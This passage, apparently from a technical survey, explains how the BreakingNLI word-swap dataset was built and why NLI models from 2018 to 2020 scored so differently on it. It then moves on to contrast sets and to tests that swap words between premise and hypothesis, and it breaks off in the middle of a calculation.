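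BreakingNLI takes its premises from SNLI's training set, which rules out unfamiliar sentences as an explanation for errors. SNLI's own test set is harder in this respect, because Bowman and colleagues put each caption in only one of the training, development and test sets. Remembering a premise doesn't help a model much, because SNLI's workers wrote hypotheses with all three labels for each caption.

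Glockner and colleagues allowed only small repairs to articles and prepositions as other changes, such as "a" to "an" before "electric guitar". They also accepted some noun phrases of more than one word, like this one, so "one word" is slightly loose.

The antonyms from WordNet needed two further checks. Both words had to be the same part of speech, which keeps the sentence grammatical, and their embeddings had to be similar enough. The measure was cosine similarity, computed on GloVe, a widely used set of embeddings:

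$$\cos(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert \, \lVert v \rVert}$$

Here $u$ and $v$ are the two words' embeddings. The value is 1 when they point in the same direction and near zero when they have little in common. Requiring a minimum value removes opposites that people rarely use in the same contexts, since one would sound odd in place of the other. The paper doesn't give the minimum, so anyone repeating the work has to choose one. In the saxophone item, the shared category keeps the replacement from sounding odd, since either instrument can sensibly follow "holding".

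For countries and nationalities, Glockner and colleagues chose pairs that are close geographically, such as Japan and China, or culturally, such as Argentina and Spain. A caption about a rice field in Japan still makes sense with "China" in place of "Japan", but much less sense with "Iceland". One item in their conference slides changes "A man starts his day in India" to "A man starts his day in Malaysia".

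The similarity checks probably make a model's error rate higher than it would be on contradictory words chosen at random. Words that can stand in for each other tend to have similar embeddings, even when they are opposites, so a model that relies heavily on embeddings may treat them as near-synonyms. Removing absurd pairs therefore leaves a larger share of pairs that such a model is likely to confuse. That seems fair, since people can easily tell India from Malaysia.

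The last automatic check removes nonsense such as "Michael Syria", which results from replacing "Jordan" in "Michael Jordan" with another country. Glockner and colleagues looked up two-word sequences, or bigrams, in a list of Wikipedia counts and discarded any sentence in which the new word formed a bigram that occurred fewer than 10 times. The saxophone item passes because "an electric" is a common bigram.

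A bigram count covers only a word's immediate neighbors, so a person has to catch replacements that mistake the word's meaning. For example, "A poster of Jordan on a bedroom wall" could become "A poster of Syria on a bedroom wall" even if the poster showed the basketball player, because "of Syria" and "Syria on" are both common enough to pass.

### Three questions for three workers

Glockner and colleagues hired workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to check the generated pairs. The workers had to pass a qualification test and have an approval rate of 99% on at least 1,000 earlier tasks. Three of them judged each pair, but they did not choose a label directly. They answered three yes/no questions:

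1. Do the two sentences describe the same event?
2. Does the hypothesis add new information to the premise?
3. Is the hypothesis incorrect or ungrammatical?

If any worker answered yes to the third question, the researchers discarded the pair. Otherwise, they turned each worker's first two answers into a label.

| Same event? | New information? | Label | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | Either answer | Contradiction | saxophone → electric guitar |
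| Yes | No | Entailment | sad → unhappy |
| Yes | Yes | Neutral | wine → champagne |

The majority label became the gold label. The saxophone item's gold label is contradiction, so under these rules at least two workers must have answered no to the first question, and none can have objected to the wording. If two had accepted that the sentences described the same event, they would presumably have treated the electric guitar as new information, making the pair neutral.

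Following SNLI's guidelines, the researchers told workers to assume that the two sentences described the same event, but the first question then asked whether they did. If workers had taken this question literally, they would always have answered yes, and the set would contain no contradictions. Most workers evidently understood it to mean whether both sentences could be true of one event, which is what the label requires.

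Some of the workers' disagreements probably come from this question. Glockner and colleagues measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for the agreement expected by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{P - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

$P$ is how often two workers gave the same item the same label, and $P_e$ is how often they would do so if they picked labels at random in the overall proportions. Kappa was 0.61 for BreakingNLI, slightly below the 0.67 for SNLI's test set, even though BreakingNLI was meant to be simpler. A high kappa is harder to reach when nearly all items have the same label, because workers would often agree by chance. If we use the gold labels' proportions, $P_e$ is about 0.78 for BreakingNLI and 0.33 for SNLI. Together with the kappas, these values imply that two workers agreed on roughly 90% of BreakingNLI's labels and about 78% of SNLI's.

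Kappa was much higher for entailment (0.90) than for contradiction (0.61), so workers seldom disagreed about whether a pair was an entailment, and most of their disagreements must have been between contradiction and neutral. The answer to the first question distinguishes those two labels. The dataset includes all three workers' labels for each pair, so users can exclude doubtful pairs.

Glockner and colleagues also estimated that people would label 94.1% of the items correctly, compared with 87.7% for SNLI. They credit the method to Gong, Luo and Zhang's *Natural Language Inference over Interaction Space* (2017), which introduced DIIN. *Breaking NLI* (2018), the notes that accompany the dataset, adds that only an earlier version of the DIIN paper describes the method.

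The estimate of human accuracy may be how often one worker's label matched the gold label. In SNLI, that figure was 89.0% across all the pairs that several workers had checked, close to the 87.7% estimated for the test set. If so, it slightly overstates human accuracy on both sets, because each worker's vote helped to decide the gold label, and it does so more for BreakingNLI, with three votes per pair, than for SNLI, with five. Discarding every sentence that any worker objected to also makes the remaining items easier. The six-point advantage over SNLI is therefore uncertain, but there is no sign that people find BreakingNLI harder.

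### What the finished set contains

BreakingNLI has 8,193 items. The paper doesn't report how many pairs the researchers generated at first, or how many each check removed.

| | SNLI test set | BreakingNLI |
|---|---|---|
| Contradictions | 3,236 | 7,164 (87.4%) |
| Entailments | 3,364 | 982 (12.0%) |
| Neutral items | 3,215 | 47 (0.6%) |
| Fleiss' kappa | 0.67 | 0.61 |
| Estimated human accuracy | 87.7% | 94.1% |

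Each item belongs to one of 14 categories. In 13 of them, most items are contradictions.

| Category | Items | Example of a swap | Usual label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antonyms | 1,147 | loves, dislikes | Contradiction |
| Synonyms | 894 | happy, joyful | Entailment |
| Cardinal numbers | 759 | five, seven | Contradiction |
| Nationalities | 755 | Greek, Italian | Contradiction |
| Drinks | 731 | lemonade, beer | Contradiction |
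| Antonyms from WordNet | 706 | sitting, standing | Contradiction |
| Colors | 699 | red, blue | Contradiction |
| Ordinal numbers | 663 | fifth, 16th | Contradiction |
| Countries | 613 | Mexico, Peru | Contradiction |
| Rooms | 595 | kitchen, bathroom | Contradiction |
| Materials | 397 | stone, glass | Contradiction |
| Vegetables | 109 | tomato, potato | Contradiction |
| Instruments | 65 | harmonica, harp | Contradiction |
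| Planets | 60 | Mars, Venus | Contradiction |

The five largest categories make up just over half of BreakingNLI, while vegetables, instruments and planets together make up less than 3%. The planets category is so small that a single item changes accuracy on it by 1.7 percentage points. The usual example from BreakingNLI, the saxophone item, comes from instruments, which is also one of the smallest categories.

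The replacements also differ in the knowledge they require. A model needs only common vocabulary to tell red from blue, but it needs some knowledge of the world to tell Mexico from Peru. Whether two numbers contradict each other also depends on how people read captions. Strictly speaking, if seven men are standing in a street, five men are standing there too. "Five" contradicts "seven" only if each number means exactly that many, which is how most people would read a description of a photograph.

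BreakingNLI has no category for hypernyms, even though its construction was supposed to use them. The set has 982 entailments but only 894 synonym items, so at least 88 entailments come from other categories. Some of these are probably hypernym swaps among the drinks, such as "champagne" to "wine". If nearly all the synonym items are entailments, as seems likely, hypernym swaps labeled as entailment make up at most about 1% of the set. BreakingNLI therefore provides very little evidence on whether a model can infer "animal" from "dog", the kind of inference that overlaps most with SNLI's annotation artifacts.

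The word lists probably explain why contradictions outnumber entailments. The eight planets give $8 \times 7 = 56$ possible swaps, all of them contradictions because the planets exclude one another. A longer list of countries or drinks gives many more. A typical word has only a few synonyms that fit the same sentence, so entailments are much rarer.

### The cues that remain

*Fast Breaking and Slow Building of textual inference models* (Shwartz, 2019) reviews the cues in SNLI's hypotheses before describing BreakingNLI. Replacing one word removes most of these cues. The person who wrote "The man is holding a saxophone" was not trying to contradict a sentence about an electric guitar, so the words the two sentences share don't reflect a writing habit tied to the new label. Glockner and colleagues also made several hypotheses from each premise, so the same shared words can appear under different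 labels. Length hardly changes either, whichever label the swap produces.

It also helps that BreakingNLI's workers only judged existing pairs, since Poliak and colleagues usually found weaker hypothesis-only cues in datasets made that way.

The new word can still be a cue. SNLI's workers often added "sad" to make a hypothesis neutral, so if a swap puts "sad" into the hypothesis, a model may lean towards neutral whatever the premise contains. Gardner and colleagues' experiment with one-word inputs suggests that such effects exist but are modest. One way to check would be to exchange premise and hypothesis in the contradictions. The correct label should stay the same, so a model that changes its answer is probably responding to where each word appears.

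Replacing one word also leaves the premise and hypothesis sharing nearly all their words under every label, so overlap can't separate BreakingNLI's contradictions from its entailments. Chien and Kalita describe the overlap shortcut as a tendency to answer "entailment" whenever the two sentences share many words. A model learns this shortcut from SNLI, where a hypothesis made up entirely of words from the premise is an entailment about 96% of the time. A model that answered "entailment" to every near-copy would be wrong on 88% of BreakingNLI.

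BreakingNLI therefore controls for artifacts in the wording of the hypothesis, but it is adversarial for any model that relies on word overlap. This complicates the question Glockner and colleagues set out to answer. A model that labels the saxophone pair an entailment may not have learned that the instruments differ, or it may have learned this and still predicted entailment because the other words are nearly identical. Correct answers on synonyms are ambiguous for the same reason, and Glockner and colleagues suspected that models get these right because of the overlap, without recognizing the synonyms.

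The skew towards contradiction creates another shortcut cue, because always answering "contradiction" is right for 87.4% of the items. A model trained on the set could learn that two nearly identical sentences contradict each other, the reverse of the overlap shortcut. Glockner and colleagues therefore advised against using BreakingNLI for training or as the main test of an NLI model, and recommended it only as a supplement to SNLI's test set.

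## How far accuracy fell on BreakingNLI, and why

Glockner and colleagues first tested three neural models that learn how words relate only from training pairs and pre-trained word embeddings. Decomposable Attention and ESIM align words across the two sentences. The Residual-Stacked-Encoder turns each sentence into a vector separately and compares only the vectors. After training on SNLI, all three models scored above 84% on its test set, but none reached 66% on BreakingNLI.

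They also tested two systems that use WordNet: KIM, which builds on ESIM, and a simple rule that needs no training. The rule labels a pair "entailment" if the original word and its replacement are synonyms or the new word is more general, and "neutral" if the new word is more specific. It labels the pair "contradiction" if the two words are antonyms or share a hypernym within two steps up WordNet's hierarchy. If WordNet lists no relation between the words, the rule gives no valid label, which counts as an error.

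| Accuracy (%) | SNLI test set | BreakingNLI | Drop (points) | BreakingNLI, MNLI added to training | BreakingNLI, SciTail added to training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decomposable Attention | 84.7 | 51.9 | 32.8 | 65.8 | 49.0 |
| Residual-Stacked-Encoder | 86.0 | 62.2 | 23.8 | 68.2 | 60.1 |
| ESIM | 87.9 | 65.6 | 22.3 | 74.9 | 67.7 |
| KIM | 88.6 | 83.5 | 5.1 | – | – |
| WordNet rule | – | 85.8 | – | – | – |

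KIM, which adds WordNet to ESIM, is less than one point more accurate than ESIM on SNLI but 17.9 points more accurate on BreakingNLI. KIM can therefore make good use of WordNet, and its gain on SNLI is small because that test set seldom requires it.

Adding MNLI to the training data raised the accuracy of the other three models by 6 to 14 points. Glockner and colleagues credited the larger amount of data, which nearly doubled. But MNLI's vocabulary is also more varied than that of photo captions, and the experiment can't separate the effects of size and vocabulary. Adding SciTail, a set of 27,026 pairs made from science exam questions, raised ESIM's accuracy by two points and lowered that of the other two models by two or three. The researchers attributed this to differences between the datasets. It seems especially important that SciTail has only entailment and neutral pairs, so a model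 can't learn from it that two words contradict each other, which is what most of BreakingNLI tests.

### Which words the models confused

Accuracy varied widely between categories. ESIM got 96.1% of the color swaps right, but only 21.0% of the ordinal numbers and 3.3% of the planets (two of 60 items). There are too few planet items to affect the total much, but ordinals, nationalities and countries make up a quarter of BreakingNLI and account for about half of ESIM's errors.

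Talman, Yli-Jyrä and Tiedemann (2018), in *Sentence Embeddings in NLI with Iterative Refinement Encoders*, ran the same test on two more models trained on SNLI, InferSent and their own HBMP. Both encode each sentence separately, as the Residual-Stacked-Encoder does. InferSent scored 65.6%, the same as ESIM, and HBMP scored 65.1%.

| Accuracy (%) by category | Decomposable Attention | ESIM | Residual-Stacked-Encoder | InferSent | KIM | WordNet rule |
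|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colors | 85.0 | 96.1 | 87.0 | 90.6 | 98.3 | 98.7 |
| Cardinal numbers | 53.5 | 75.5 | 53.1 | 49.4 | 93.4 | 98.6 |
| Antonyms | 41.6 | 70.4 | 58.2 | 51.6 | 86.5 | 95.5 |
| Nationalities | 37.5 | 35.9 | 70.9 | 47.3 | 73.5 | 78.5 |
| Countries | 15.2 | 25.4 | 66.2 | 77.2 | 70.8 | 100.0 |
| Ordinal numbers | 2.1 | 21.0 | 5.4 | 7.4 | 56.6 | 40.7 |
| Planets | 31.7 | 3.3 | 21.7 | 75.0 | 5.0 | 100.0 |
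| Synonyms | 97.5 | 99.7 | 86.1 | 99.6 | 92.1 | 70.5 |

ESIM and InferSent have the same overall accuracy on BreakingNLI but make very different errors. InferSent is about 50 points better on countries, while ESIM is about 26 points better on cardinal numbers. A model's overall score is therefore weak evidence of which relations it has learned.

KIM's scores show that a model may not use a fact that is available to it. The WordNet rule gets every planet and country example right, so WordNet must relate those words. But KIM got only three of the 60 planet examples right and missed 29% of the country examples. Either its list of relations left out some of the ones it needed, or the model did not use them.

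### Close vectors and rare pairs

Glockner and colleagues tested two explanations for the errors on contradictions. One is that the two words, such as "Mexico" and "Peru", have nearly the same embedding. They grouped Decomposable Attention's answers by the cosine similarity of the original word and its replacement:

| Similarity of the two words | Share of swaps labeled correctly (%) |
|---|---|
| 0.5 to 0.6 | 46.2 |
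| 0.6 to 0.7 | 42.3 |
| 0.7 to 0.8 | 37.5 |
| 0.8 to 0.9 | 29.7 |
| 0.9 to 1.0 | 20.2 |

Accuracy falls steadily as the two words' vectors get closer. Decomposable Attention is the most vulnerable model because it keeps its embeddings fixed during training, so it can't learn to move the vectors of easily confused words apart.

The trend may partly reflect differences between categories. Ordinals such as "fifth" and "sixth" presumably have some of the closest vectors, and Decomposable Attention got nearly all of the ordinals wrong, perhaps for other reasons as well. Close vectors also don't make every model fail. All of these networks start from GloVe embeddings, yet the three that encode sentences separately got between 66% and 81% of the countries right, against 15% and 25% for the two that align words. This is possibly because an aligning model pairs "Mexico" with "Peru" for their similarity,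 and then computes almost no difference between them. But that can't fully explain the results, since the separate encoders also did very badly on ordinals.

The other explanation is that the model rarely saw the two words opposed in training. For each swap, Glockner and colleagues counted the SNLI training contradictions with the original word in the premise and the replacement in the hypothesis. They then grouped ESIM's accuracy by that count:

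| Training contradictions with the pair | 0 | 1–4 | 5–9 | 10–49 | 50–99 | 100 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESIM's accuracy (%) | 40.2 | 70.6 | 91.4 | 92.1 | 97.5 | 98.5 |

This is the stronger of the two patterns, and it fits the categories well. Captions often mention colors, and workers often changed one color to another to make a false caption. Captions rarely mention planets such as Venus, because few people photograph them.

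Glockner and colleagues called this a very inefficient way to learn simple facts about words. A person who knows that Peru and Mexico are different countries doesn't need to see them contrasted. Five to nine examples of a pair are enough for 91% accuracy, but there are many pairs. A list of 100 countries gives $100 \times 99 = 9{,}900$ ordered swaps, so a model that needs a few examples of each would need tens of thousands of captions about countries alone.

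The 40.2% for pairs with no such examples shows that ESIM generalizes somewhat. The comparison is also only a correlation, because the researchers did not add or remove training pairs to test the effect. Pairs that are common in training often consist of everyday words, which may be easier for a model anyway.

### Why synonyms look easy

On synonyms, Decomposable Attention scored 97.5% and ESIM 99.7%, well above the WordNet rule's 70.5%. Glockner and colleagues suspected that word overlap explained these high scores. Good knowledge of synonyms is an unlikely explanation, because the same models fail to distinguish Mexico from Peru.

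Li, Liu and colleagues (2019) report figures that can check this in *Several Experiments on Investigating Pretraining and Knowledge-Enhanced Models for Natural Language Inference*. They tested ten models trained on SNLI and reported recall and precision for each label. Recall is the share of items with a given label that the model labels correctly. Precision is the share of items the model gives that label that actually have it.

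ESIM's recall on entailment was 99.4%, but its precision was only 22.6%. It found about 976 of the 982 entailments by answering "entailment" roughly 4,300 times, on more than half of the set. GenPool, which encodes the sentences separately, gave that answer about 6,000 times. These models' high scores on synonyms are therefore almost no evidence that they know synonyms. BERT also found 98% of the entailments, but it answered "entailment" only about 1,200 times.

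Li and colleagues also checked the 982 entailments by hand and found that 950 are paraphrases. Paraphrases entail each other, so these pairs can't test whether a model can identify the direction of an entailment. In the other 32 pairs, the entailment holds in only one direction, as from "champagne" to "wine". Li and colleagues swapped the premise and hypothesis in these 32 pairs to see whether the models would stop answering "entailment". The number of "entailment" answers fell by 31 for BERT (97 percentage points), 25 for KIM, 8 for ESIM and 0 for GenPool. The sample is tiny, but the results are consistent with the precision figures.

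### What the skew towards contradiction does

Most of BreakingNLI's 8,193 items are contradictions, so overall accuracy is mainly a measure of recall on that label. If $R_C$, $R_E$ and $R_N$ are the recalls on contradictions, entailments and neutral items, then

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{7164\,R_C + 982\,R_E + 47\,R_N}{8193} \approx 0.874\,R_C + 0.120\,R_E + 0.006\,R_N$$

A program that always answers "contradiction" scores $7164/8193$, or 87.4%, on BreakingNLI. That beats every system in the 2018 paper, including KIM and the WordNet rule. The same program would get 33% on SNLI's test set.

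Each figure below is the average of the entailment and contradiction recalls that Li and colleagues reported, so the two labels have equal weight. GPT here is OpenAI's original 2018 model, which they fine-tuned on SNLI like the other models.

| (%) | Entailment recall | Contradiction recall | Overall accuracy | Mean of the two recalls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "contradiction" | 0 | 100 | 87.4 | 50.0 |
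| GenPool | 99.3 | 27.5 | 36.0 | 63.4 |
| ESIM | 99.4 | 46.6 | 52.7 | 73.0 |
| GPT | 84.9 | 72.6 | 74.0 | 78.8 |
| KIM | 97.3 | 79.0 | 80.8 | 88.2 |
| BERT | 98.0 | 93.0 | 93.2 | 95.5 |

Always giving the same answer beats KIM by almost seven points on overall accuracy but comes last on the mean of the two recalls, as it should. However, a model can get half of that mean with little effort by treating near-copies as entailments. GenPool's mean is 63.4%, even though it misses almost three quarters of the contradictions. It is safer to read the two recalls side by side.

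GPT's errors differed from ESIM's. ESIM labeled most of the contradictions it missed as entailments, as if the new word made no difference. GPT's precision on neutral items was 1.3%, which implies that it labeled about 1,800 items neutral in a set with 47 neutral items. It may have detected the new word but treated it as extra information.

BreakingNLI's skew towards contradictions did not by itself cause the falls of 2018. Talman and colleagues report HBMP's recall for each label on SNLI as 90.5% on entailments, 87.7% on contradictions and 81.5% on neutral items. If SNLI had BreakingNLI's label proportions, HBMP would have scored about 88% on it, slightly more than its actual 86.6%. HBMP must therefore have scored only 65.1% on BreakingNLI because the contradictions there are harder for it than SNLI's. But the skew does make the fall look larger for any model that tends to label near-copies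 as entailments. If BreakingNLI had equal numbers of entailments and contradictions, and no neutral items, the ESIM that Li and colleagues tested would have scored 73% instead of 53%.

Glockner and colleagues warned against using BreakingNLI as a main evaluation for this reason, but later papers often quote the overall accuracy without mentioning the skew.

### One model, three scores

The 52.7% for ESIM is 13 points below the 65.6% that Glockner and colleagues reported for the same architecture trained on the same dataset. Richardson, Hu and colleagues (2019) reported 68.7% for ESIM in *Probing Natural Language Inference Models through Semantic Fragments*. Their ESIM scored 88.5% on SNLI and Glockner's scored 87.9%, so such differences are hard to predict from a model's SNLI score. KIM varied less, with 83.5% in the first paper and 80.8% in the later one.

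Accuracy varies somewhat by chance, because training starts from random weights and takes the examples in random order. Zhou, Nie and colleagues (2020) measured this variation in *The Curse of Performance Instability in Analysis Datasets* by training each of several models ten times on SNLI and MNLI together. ESIM averaged 78.5% on BreakingNLI with a standard deviation of 1.0 point, compared with 0.2 points on SNLI. A gap of 13 or 16 points is far too large to be chance, unless training on SNLI alone is much less stable. Differences in code or training settings are more likely to be the cause.

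Zhou and colleagues also explained why scores on such sets move around more than those on ordinary test sets. Let $C_i$ be 1 if a model gets item $i$ right and 0 if it gets it wrong. The variance of accuracy over repeated training runs, for a set of $N$ items, is

$$\mathrm{Var}(Acc) = \frac{1}{N^2}\sum_i \mathrm{Var}(C_i) + \frac{2}{N^2}\sum_{i<j}\mathrm{Cov}(C_i, C_j)$$

The first term measures how much the answers to single items change from run to run, and the second measures how much they change together. For BERT on BreakingNLI, the standard deviation was 0.38 points, but the first term alone would have made it 0.12. About 90% of the variance therefore came from groups of items that flipped between right and wrong together, which makes sense for a set with hundreds of number swaps and hundreds of country swaps. BERT's score varies about as much as it would on 800 unrelated items, a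 tenth of BreakingNLI's size.

Small differences between models on BreakingNLI therefore deserve little attention, including the gains and losses of two or three points from SciTail. The gain from MNLI is more believable because the same researchers trained all three models and all three improved.

### The recovery with pre-training

BreakingNLI stopped being difficult within about a year. Chien and Kalita fine-tuned BERT and MT-DNN on MNLI. MT-DNN is a version of BERT trained further on nine language tasks at once. The four models they tested scored between 92.2% and 94.8%, close to the estimated human accuracy of 94.1%.

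They compared these scores with the 2018 figures for ESIM and KIM, which were trained on SNLI. The comparison therefore mixes the effect of pre-training with that of different NLI data, and MNLI is known to help. Richardson and colleagues separated the two effects by training BERT on SNLI alone, where it scored 94.3%, and on SNLI and MNLI together, where it scored 95.8%. Nearly all of BERT's lead over ESIM, which scored 68.7%, must therefore come from the model and its pre-training.

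| Model | NLI training data | Accuracy on a standard set (%) | BreakingNLI (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT base (Chien and Kalita) | MNLI | 84.2 (MNLI) | 92.2 |
| BERT large (Chien and Kalita) | MNLI | 85.8 (MNLI) | 94.2 |
| MT-DNN base (Chien and Kalita) | MNLI | 84.2 (MNLI) | 92.9 |
| MT-DNN large (Chien and Kalita) | MNLI | 86.7 (MNLI) | 94.8 |
| BERT base (Richardson and colleagues) | SNLI | 90.7 (SNLI) | 94.3 |
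| BERT base (Richardson and colleagues) | SNLI and MNLI | 91.0 (SNLI) | 95.8 |
| BERT base (Zhou and colleagues) | SNLI and MNLI | 91.2 (SNLI) | 95.5 |
| RoBERTa large (Zhou and colleagues) | SNLI and MNLI | 93.1 (SNLI) | 97.5 |

All of these models do better on BreakingNLI than on the standard set, so their drop is negative, as we would expect if the items are as simple as they look. People also do better on BreakingNLI.

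BERT learned from the same SNLI pairs as ESIM, which did poorly on BreakingNLI in 2018. In those pairs, a hypothesis made up of the premise's words is nearly always an entailment, yet BERT still rejected 93% of BreakingNLI's contradictions. So the overlap cue in SNLI doesn't force a model to label every near-copy an entailment, at least when the model has already learned a good deal about the words. BERT does much worse on sentences that rearrange words without replacing any.

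Some kinds of pre-training worked better than others. In Li and colleagues' experiments, GPT scored about 74%. Adding ELMo, pre-trained word representations that change with the context, raised their ESIM's accuracy by only about two points. Model size seems to matter little. Chien and Kalita's larger BERT scored two points higher than the smaller one, and they concluded that a model doesn't need many layers to learn the meanings of words. Over Zhou and colleagues' ten runs, the gap was only 0.2 points.

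Li and colleagues compared the items that only BERT got right with those that only KIM got right. KIM did better when WordNet lists the relation between the two words, as with "inside" and "outside" in a caption about people at a café. BERT did better when the description of a neighborhood changed from "sun-lit" to "moon-lit", a word pair missing from WordNet. It also did better on a swap of "South Korean" for "North Korean". WordNet does relate "north" and "south", but KIM's alignment step had not given those two words enough weight.

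### Errors in the answer key

RoBERTa's 97.5% is above the human estimate, but this doesn't show that it is better than people at this task, because the estimate probably describes single workers, while the gold labels come from a majority. Some of the remaining errors may also be due to wrong gold labels.

Li and colleagues found a number of inconsistent gold labels. In one premise, a woman at a market sits among "onions, eggs, tomatoes, beans, and many other things". One hypothesis replaces the tomatoes with carrots, and another replaces them with pumpkins. The two changes are logically the same, yet one is labelled neutral and the other contradiction. Neutral seems better for both, because the "many other things" could include either vegetable. The rule that co-hyponyms exclude each other works when a man holds one instrument, but not when the premise gives an open-ended list.

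Items with doubtful labels can't explain much of the fall in 2018. ESIM got only 31.2% of the vegetable swaps right, but the WordNet rule, which would usually answer "contradiction" on them, got 86.2%, so most of their gold labels must be contradictions. At 97.5% accuracy, though, a model gets only about 200 items wrong in the whole set, and a few dozen doubtful labels would be a sizeable share of those errors. BreakingNLI can no longer do much to separate strong models. Richardson and colleagues had already taken BERT's score as a sign that the field needed harder tests.

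### No published scores for current models

There appear to be no published BreakingNLI results for the language models of 2024 to 2026. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis tested current models on MNLI and two other NLI datasets instead. This gap is not surprising, since older models had nearly solved BreakingNLI by 2020. Developers had also lost interest in NLI tests generally. According to *Lost in Inference* (2024), among papers announcing large language models, only the GPT-3 paper had reported an NLI score, and only on one dataset.

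A high score today would also be hard to interpret. The items have been public since 2018, and BreakingNLI is included in *tasksource* (2023), a collection of datasets for training and testing models on many tasks. A model trained on that collection could have learned the answers, or just that near-identical sentences usually contradict each other.

*Evaluating Semantic Relation Knowledge through Bidirectional Relation Prediction from Gloss Pairs* (2026) ran a related test of whether seventeen language models could recognize antonyms, hypernyms and words for wholes and their parts from pairs of definitions. Only eight beat random guessing overall, although at least fifteen did so on antonyms. This doesn't imply that the models would confuse a saxophone with a guitar in BreakingNLI, because judging definitions without a sentence is a very different task from judging captions. In *MERGE*, Zgreabăn,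 Deoskar and Abzianidze (2025) criticized BreakingNLI's word replacements for changing the reasoning an item requires and for lacking variety, and tested Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 on new replacements instead.

The prompt can affect a model's accuracy more than the swapped words do. On 523 SNLI items with an antonym swapped in, GPT-3.5 scored 42.8% in one prompt setting and 87.2% in another, according to *A Comprehensive Capability Analysis of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 Series Models* (2023). *Talking the Talk Does Not Entail Walking the Walk* (2024) tested whether models could tell if one verb entails another, outside any sentence, and Llama 3's accuracy ranged from 27% to 63% depending on the form of the question. Both models are now far behind the best, but prompting is still a problem for any model that has not been trained on NLI data.

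The most important instruction for BreakingNLI is to assume that both sentences describe the same event. Without it, a model that can distinguish Mexico from Peru could still answer "neutral" and so get most of the 7,164 contradictions wrong. Tests of current models should therefore report neutral and entailment errors on these contradictions separately, since only the entailment errors suggest that the model failed to distinguish the words.

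## Tests that swap or edit words and compare the answers before and after

BreakingNLI gives a model one accuracy figure for sentences in which a word has changed. In a paired test, researchers also score the original version of each altered item and compare the model's two answers. They can then see whether the change in wording changed the answer, and whether it should have.

Accuracy before and after the change is not enough for this. Suppose a model labels 80 of 100 original items correctly and 60 of their altered versions. It may have got both versions right in as many as 60 pairs or as few as 40, depending on how far its errors overlap. If $a$ and $b$ are the two accuracies, the share of pairs with both answers right, $c$, can lie anywhere in the range

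$$\max(0,\ a + b - 1) \le c \le \min(a, b)$$

Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, proposed reporting contrast consistency, the share of contrast sets in which a model labels every item correctly. A contrast set consists of a test item and versions of it that an expert has edited slightly, usually so that the correct label changes.

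Gardner and colleagues built contrast sets for ten datasets. None of the ten is for NLI, but the film reviews show what scoring the pairs adds. BERT, classifying reviews as favorable or unfavorable, scored 93.8% on the original test set and 84.2% on the edited reviews. Its consistency, the share of pairs in which it got both reviews right, was 77.8%. That is about the lowest share the two accuracies allow, so BERT almost never got both reviews in a pair wrong. In the remaining 22% of pairs, it must have given both reviews the same answer, although the edit had reversed the correct one. People did about equally well on both versions (94.3% and 93.9%), so the edits had not made the reviews harder to judge. Gardner and colleagues warned that high consistency proves less than low consistency, because experts can write only a few of the possible edits.

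### Swapping two words between premise and hypothesis

In *Behavior Analysis of NLI Models*, Sanchez Carmona, Mitchell and Riedel (2018) looked for SNLI training pairs with a word in the premise and its antonym, hypernym (a more general term) or hyponym (a more specific term) in the hypothesis, then swapped the two words. In one pair, the premise is "A little girl hugs her brother on a footbridge in a forest" and the hypothesis is "A pair of siblings are on a bridge." Every footbridge is a bridge, so this is an entailment. After the swap, the premise says "bridge" and the hypothesis says "footbridge." The label is now neutral, because the bridge may not be a footbridge.

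The swap adds no new words, and each sentence differs by only one word from one the model saw in training. But the swapped words don't always decide the label. For example, one premise describes a soccer game at sunset and its hypothesis a basketball game at sunrise, which conflict over the sport whatever the time of day. Sanchez Carmona and colleagues therefore repeated the swaps on pairs that were identical except for the two swapped words, such as "A soccer game occurring at sunset" and "A soccer game occurring at sunrise". They relabeled the hypernym swaps by hand and threw out any that made no sense.

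The models tested were ESIM, Decomposable Attention and a conditional encoder. The conditional encoder is a weaker recurrent network that uses its encoding of the premise when it reads the hypothesis, and it starts without pre-trained embeddings.

| Accuracy (%) before → after the swap | ESIM | Decomposable Attention | Conditional encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antonyms, original sentences | 97.0 → 93.3 | 94.6 → 94.6 | 82.0 → 73.2 |
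| Antonyms, one shared sentence | 95.3 → 93.3 | 95.8 → 92.9 | 50.8 → 48.0 |
| Hypernyms, original sentences | 89.8 → 64.8 | 81.9 → 69.1 | 82.8 → 54.3 |
| Hypernyms, one shared sentence | 77.1 → 57.6 | 84.9 → 78.8 | 74.2 → 53.4 |

To explain these results, they defined three factors:

- *Insensitivity* is a model's tendency to keep its old answer on an altered item that resembles the original.
- An *unseen word pair* is one that never occurs in the training data in its new order, for example with "sunrise" in the premise and "sunset" in the hypothesis.
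- *Polarity* is the label that a word pair most often had in training. A model that relies on it treats the pair as a cue and doesn't need to know what the words mean.

### Looking robust because the label stayed the same

Swapping antonyms such as "sunrise" and "sunset" between the premise and the hypothesis leaves the label as contradiction, because the two words contradict each other in either order. A model that ignored the swap would therefore lose no accuracy, which may be why ESIM and Decomposable Attention seem to handle swapped antonyms well.

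To find out whether the models were doing this, Sanchez Carmona and colleagues changed the same items in a different way, replacing one antonym with a word close in meaning to the other. "An elderly woman sitting on a bench" contradicts "A young mother sits down", but is neutral with "An aged mother sits down", since the woman may or may not be a mother. About half of these replacements changed the label. ESIM's accuracy fell from 97.0% to about 72% overall, and was 55.4% on the 294 items whose label had changed. In 100 of its 131 errors on those items, ESIM had kept its previous answer.

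Polarity also helps a model on antonym swaps. In 89% of the swapped items, the usual training label for the two words in their new order was contradiction, so a lookup table of word pairs would score 89%, not far below ESIM's 93.3%. The lookup table fails on orders that never appeared in training, and the models did badly there too. ESIM scored 60.0%, the conditional encoder 40.0%, and Decomposable Attention 50.0%, compared with 98% on the other swapped antonyms. Only 40 of the 620 items had an unseen order, so ESIM's 60.0% could easily be off by 15 points, but the gap between seen and unseen orders is too large to be chance. It also agrees with BreakingNLI, where ESIM did worst on words it had never seen opposed in training.

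Swapping hypernyms changed the label in about 42% of the original sentence pairs. ESIM scored 31.5% on these, roughly what random guessing would give. Its accuracy on the remaining 58%, $x$, follows from the overall figure:

$$0.42 \times 31.5 + 0.58 \times x = 64.8 \quad\Rightarrow\quad x \approx 89$$

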